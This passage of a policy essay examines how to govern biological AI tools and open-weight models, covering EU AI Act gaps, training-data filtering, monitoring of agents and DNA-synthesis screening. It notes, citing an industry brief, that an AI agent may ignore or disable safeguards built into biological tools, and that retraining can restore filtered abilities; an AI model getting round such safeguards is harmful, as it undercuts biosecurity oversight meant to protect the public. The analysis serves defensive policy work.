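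This survey may undercount safeguards. The researchers checked by hand every model for which the software had reported a safeguard, but not every model for which it had reported none, so they removed false positives but may have left false negatives. They also saw little of the tools that drug companies build for their own use. Many of the models may not need safeguards, since a tool that predicts whether a drug molecule will dissolve, for example, poses little danger. The surveys show that safeguards are rare, but not how many dangerous tools lack them, which a legislator would need to know.

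The share of models that count as open also depends on the definition. About 23% of the models Epoch AI studied had open weights, but 58% had public code for running them and 46% had public training data. Since many tools are cheap to train, a laboratory could sometimes rebuild one from its code and data even if the weights were private.

### The gap in European rules

The European Commission can designate a model with modest training compute as a systemic risk, but only if the model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the usual test. Training must have used more than 10²³ operations, and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that takes in and produces protein sequences appears to fail the second requirement.

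In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) called this a dangerous blind spot. She argues that chatbots mainly help more people attempt an attack, whereas biological models could make an attack far more devastating, so the guidance leaves out the models that could lead to the worst outcomes. She suggests two ways the Commission could close the gap without changing the law. It could say that protein and DNA sequences are a kind of language, or it could use another paragraph of the guidelines, which allows a model that fails the usual test to qualify "exceptionally" if it is general enough and performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

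The second route looks stronger. The guidelines refer to language "in the form of text or audio", which is hard to apply to amino acids. But the Act's criteria for systemic risk include biological sequences as a type of input and output, and including them would be odd if no biological model could ever qualify.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) tests the argument on ESM3, a family of protein models, and finds support on both sides. The Act's preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. But the guidelines include models of "physical systems" in their examples of models that fall outside this category. The paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

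They attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ training operations to the smallest version, the only one that anyone can download. Hopkins attributes about the same amount to the largest version and is almost certainly right, which weakens their case. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (unit of training data). With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, the smallest version would have taken about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, well below the threshold. The downloadable version therefore probably fails both parts of the test. The largest version passes the compute part, but its developer already offers it only through a filtered online service.

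The Commission replies in the guidelines that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives it such a wide range of capabilities. This is a fair account of generality but is little help in judging danger. The guidelines are also not binding and call for case-by-case assessment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

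Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission designate ESM3 under its existing powers and then revise the guidelines. Legislators could also amend the Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose, or add biological models to the EU's export-control list. Amending the Act would be cleanest because it would end the argument over what "general" means, but it would take years.

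None of these changes had happened when their analysis appeared in May 2026. The proposed EU Biotech Act would instead create an advisory group to monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models in biology, and would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk biotechnology products, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The group's monitoring could inform later rules, but it would place no duty on model developers.

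Closing the gap would still cover fewer tools than its advocates may hope, because universities build most of the models in Epoch AI's survey and the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Hopkins considers that exemption narrow, since it does not protect commercial models, but it would still cover much academic work. Article 55 is also better suited to companies with compliance departments than to a five-person laboratory.

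### General models that operate biological tools

Biological tools are hard to use. A user has to choose the right one, prepare the data, often write some code and interpret technical output. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects people to instead send biological questions to AI agents, which will run several narrow tools and explain the results in plain language.

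The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on this combination cites a RAND test in which agents could already do the initial work of selecting and operating tools. The brief warns that an agent might also recreate a restricted tool from published papers, or help restore abilities that a tool's developer deliberately left out. An agent may also ignore or disable the safeguards inside a single tool, so those safeguards are unlikely to be enough.

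However, when an agent uses biological tools, its developer can also see how tools that nobody else monitors are being used. The Forum says its members cannot watch all biological tools, but can watch what their own agents do with them. Warning signs may be spread over many steps, such as running programs and opening data, so monitoring designed for chat would miss some of them. For risky workflows, the brief suggests extra authorisation, logging and human review.

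A regulator could count an agent's use of biological tools as part of what a large developer must test and monitor. This seems the most promising way to extend existing duties to those tools, since it needs no new rule for the laboratories that make them. It would not cover an expert who runs the tools without an AI agent, or an open-weight agent using an open tool, where no company monitors either the agent or the tool. The brief is preliminary and comes from an industry body whose members sell such agents, but its main claim, that the tools' own safeguards are insufficient, implies more work for those members.

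### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model matters most for biosecurity if it has the capabilities that companies restrict in their closed models. In general ability, the best open-weight models now trail closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for the best American one, Ergo. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, the model's score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier with a biology filter.

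Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI found that open models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Barry found a longer lag for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and estimated a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

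None of these figures is specific to biology, where the delay could be longer. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on a coding test but scored only 35.7 on scientific tasks, where Opus 5.5 scored 61.2 and Astra 67.9. Ergo scored 21.3. These tasks do not measure biological risk either, but the results are a reason to doubt that a model that matches Fable 5.1 overall also matches it in laboratory work. Raschka also counts only public models, so the gap to companies' internal models is larger.

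### Leaving dangerous material out of training

An open-weight developer can't filter prompts after release, so it has to build any protection into the model. The usual proposal is to remove dangerous material from the training data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%. General progress between the two models therefore added far more hacking ability than the removal took away, and the same could happen in biology.

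Some developers of biological tools already leave certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of their training data. Epoch AI's examples are Evo 2, a DNA model, and the open version of ESM3. The developer of Beam, a general-purpose open-weight model, tested it on virology questions, but testing alone does not remove any data or capabilities.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how long such protection lasts. The researchers trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dual-use biology filtered out. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on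 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, often failed within a few hundred steps.

This is an impressive result, but a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool, which nearly all commercial agents have. The models were also far smaller than Kimi or Ergo, and a larger one might infer some of the information removed from its training data. The researchers tested harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, using multiple-choice questions, which are a poor measure of practical help in a laboratory.

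The protection may be weaker in biological tools. Epoch AI warns that a user with the weights can recover an excluded ability by retraining the model on suitable data. Someone who already works with the pathogen is likely to have such data. Exclusion therefore holds back novices better than experts, although experts get the most from these tools.

### Duties that could still apply

Hopkins argues in *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models* that controls on biological models may have to come earlier in their life cycle than controls on chatbots. The Belfer Center attributes the risk to the combination of models, biological datasets and manufacturing, which suggests that duties could apply to each.

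| Duty | Open-weight general model | Biological AI tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Practical for a large company | Practical only if most tools get a short check | No second chance after release |
| Data controls | Promising against novices | Used by a few developers | Retraining or added information can restore the ability |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Useful where users rent the model | Limited, since users can run most tools themselves | Copies remain elsewhere |
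| DNA-synthesis checks | Apply whichever model the customer used | Same | Cover only people who order DNA from a screened supplier |

A developer cannot recall published weights after a bad test result, so it should test the model before release, including in forms that users could plausibly create by modifying it. Full tests for every biological tool would be wasteful. A regulator could ask every developer for a short self-assessment and require expert tests only for the few tools that raise concern. RAND plans a calculator that estimates a model's risk from features the developer enters, but stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so someone would need to check a sample of their answers.

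Legislators could restrict access to the most sensitive datasets and also ask developers to exclude them from training. Access rules would apply even to small laboratories that fall below every compute threshold. They work best for unpublished data, because sequences already published have been widely copied.

Sites that distribute models could require a risk assessment before listing a tool and take down any tool that a regulator has flagged. This would slow distribution but not stop it. For the most worrying tools, it would be better for the developer to keep the weights private and run the tool as an online service. NTI has proposed a framework for this kind of managed access, which sets risk levels, gives different users different access and verifies that users are legitimate. The developer could then vet users and log their activity, which it can't do once the weights are public. However,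 a university that developed such a tool would have to pay for the servers, and scientists would lose the freedom to modify it.

**DNA synthesis.** Checks on DNA orders do not require the supplier to know which model produced a design. But Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found some AI-designed sequences could pass the screening then in use, and that their work prompted improvements. The Frontier Model Forum cites later tests in which upgraded software caught some such sequences. Coverage is also uneven. In its Biotech Act proposal, the European Commission says that national screening rules in the EU diverge or do not exist. Screening is still the most useful of the four against open tools because it is the only one that applies after a model has spread.

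A government could also ban open weights altogether. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it. A ban would have removed American models such as Ergo but left Kimi, a stronger model, available from China.

### Whether strict duties drive users away

Strict filters, compulsory logs and the fear of being reported give biologists a reason to move to models that nobody monitors. If enough of them do, the public may be less safe than under looser rules.

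The reply is that people who leave get weaker help. Anthropic's avian influenza case fits this, since the company estimated that the researcher who avoided the stronger filters got mainly clerical help. But that researcher was still using Claude, where Anthropic could find the activity. Anthropic would have had no record of the activity if it had taken place on a downloaded model.

The strength of the reply depends on the danger in question. For a novice who needs competent advice on known techniques, some fixed level of model ability is enough. Closed models may have reached that level in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI added their precautions, and open-weight models follow within months. Once open-weight models pass it, anyone willing to look elsewhere can get the help that a closed model's filter blocks. The filter may still stop people who use only the best-known chatbot, and novices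 are perhaps the most likely to do so.

An expert team trying to make something new, by contrast, gains from each improvement at the frontier. Having only open-weight models would keep it permanently several months behind, and further behind in science if Amazon's figures are a guide. Monitoring and vetting therefore remain worthwhile for the strongest capabilities even when good open-weight models exist. The objection is much stronger against strict filters on ordinary biology, because they annoy many scientists and mostly withhold what an open-weight model would supply.

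Nobody has published a measurement of how many users move to open-weight models. Anthropic's changes to its biology filter offer a way to measure this. The filter was very strict when Fable 5 launched in June 2026 and much looser from August. Companies that host open-weight models could count how much of their traffic concerned biology before, between and after those dates, without identifying anyone. A rise in June that reversed in August would be good evidence that the strict filter led users to switch, at least among those who use hosted open-weight models rather than run their own.
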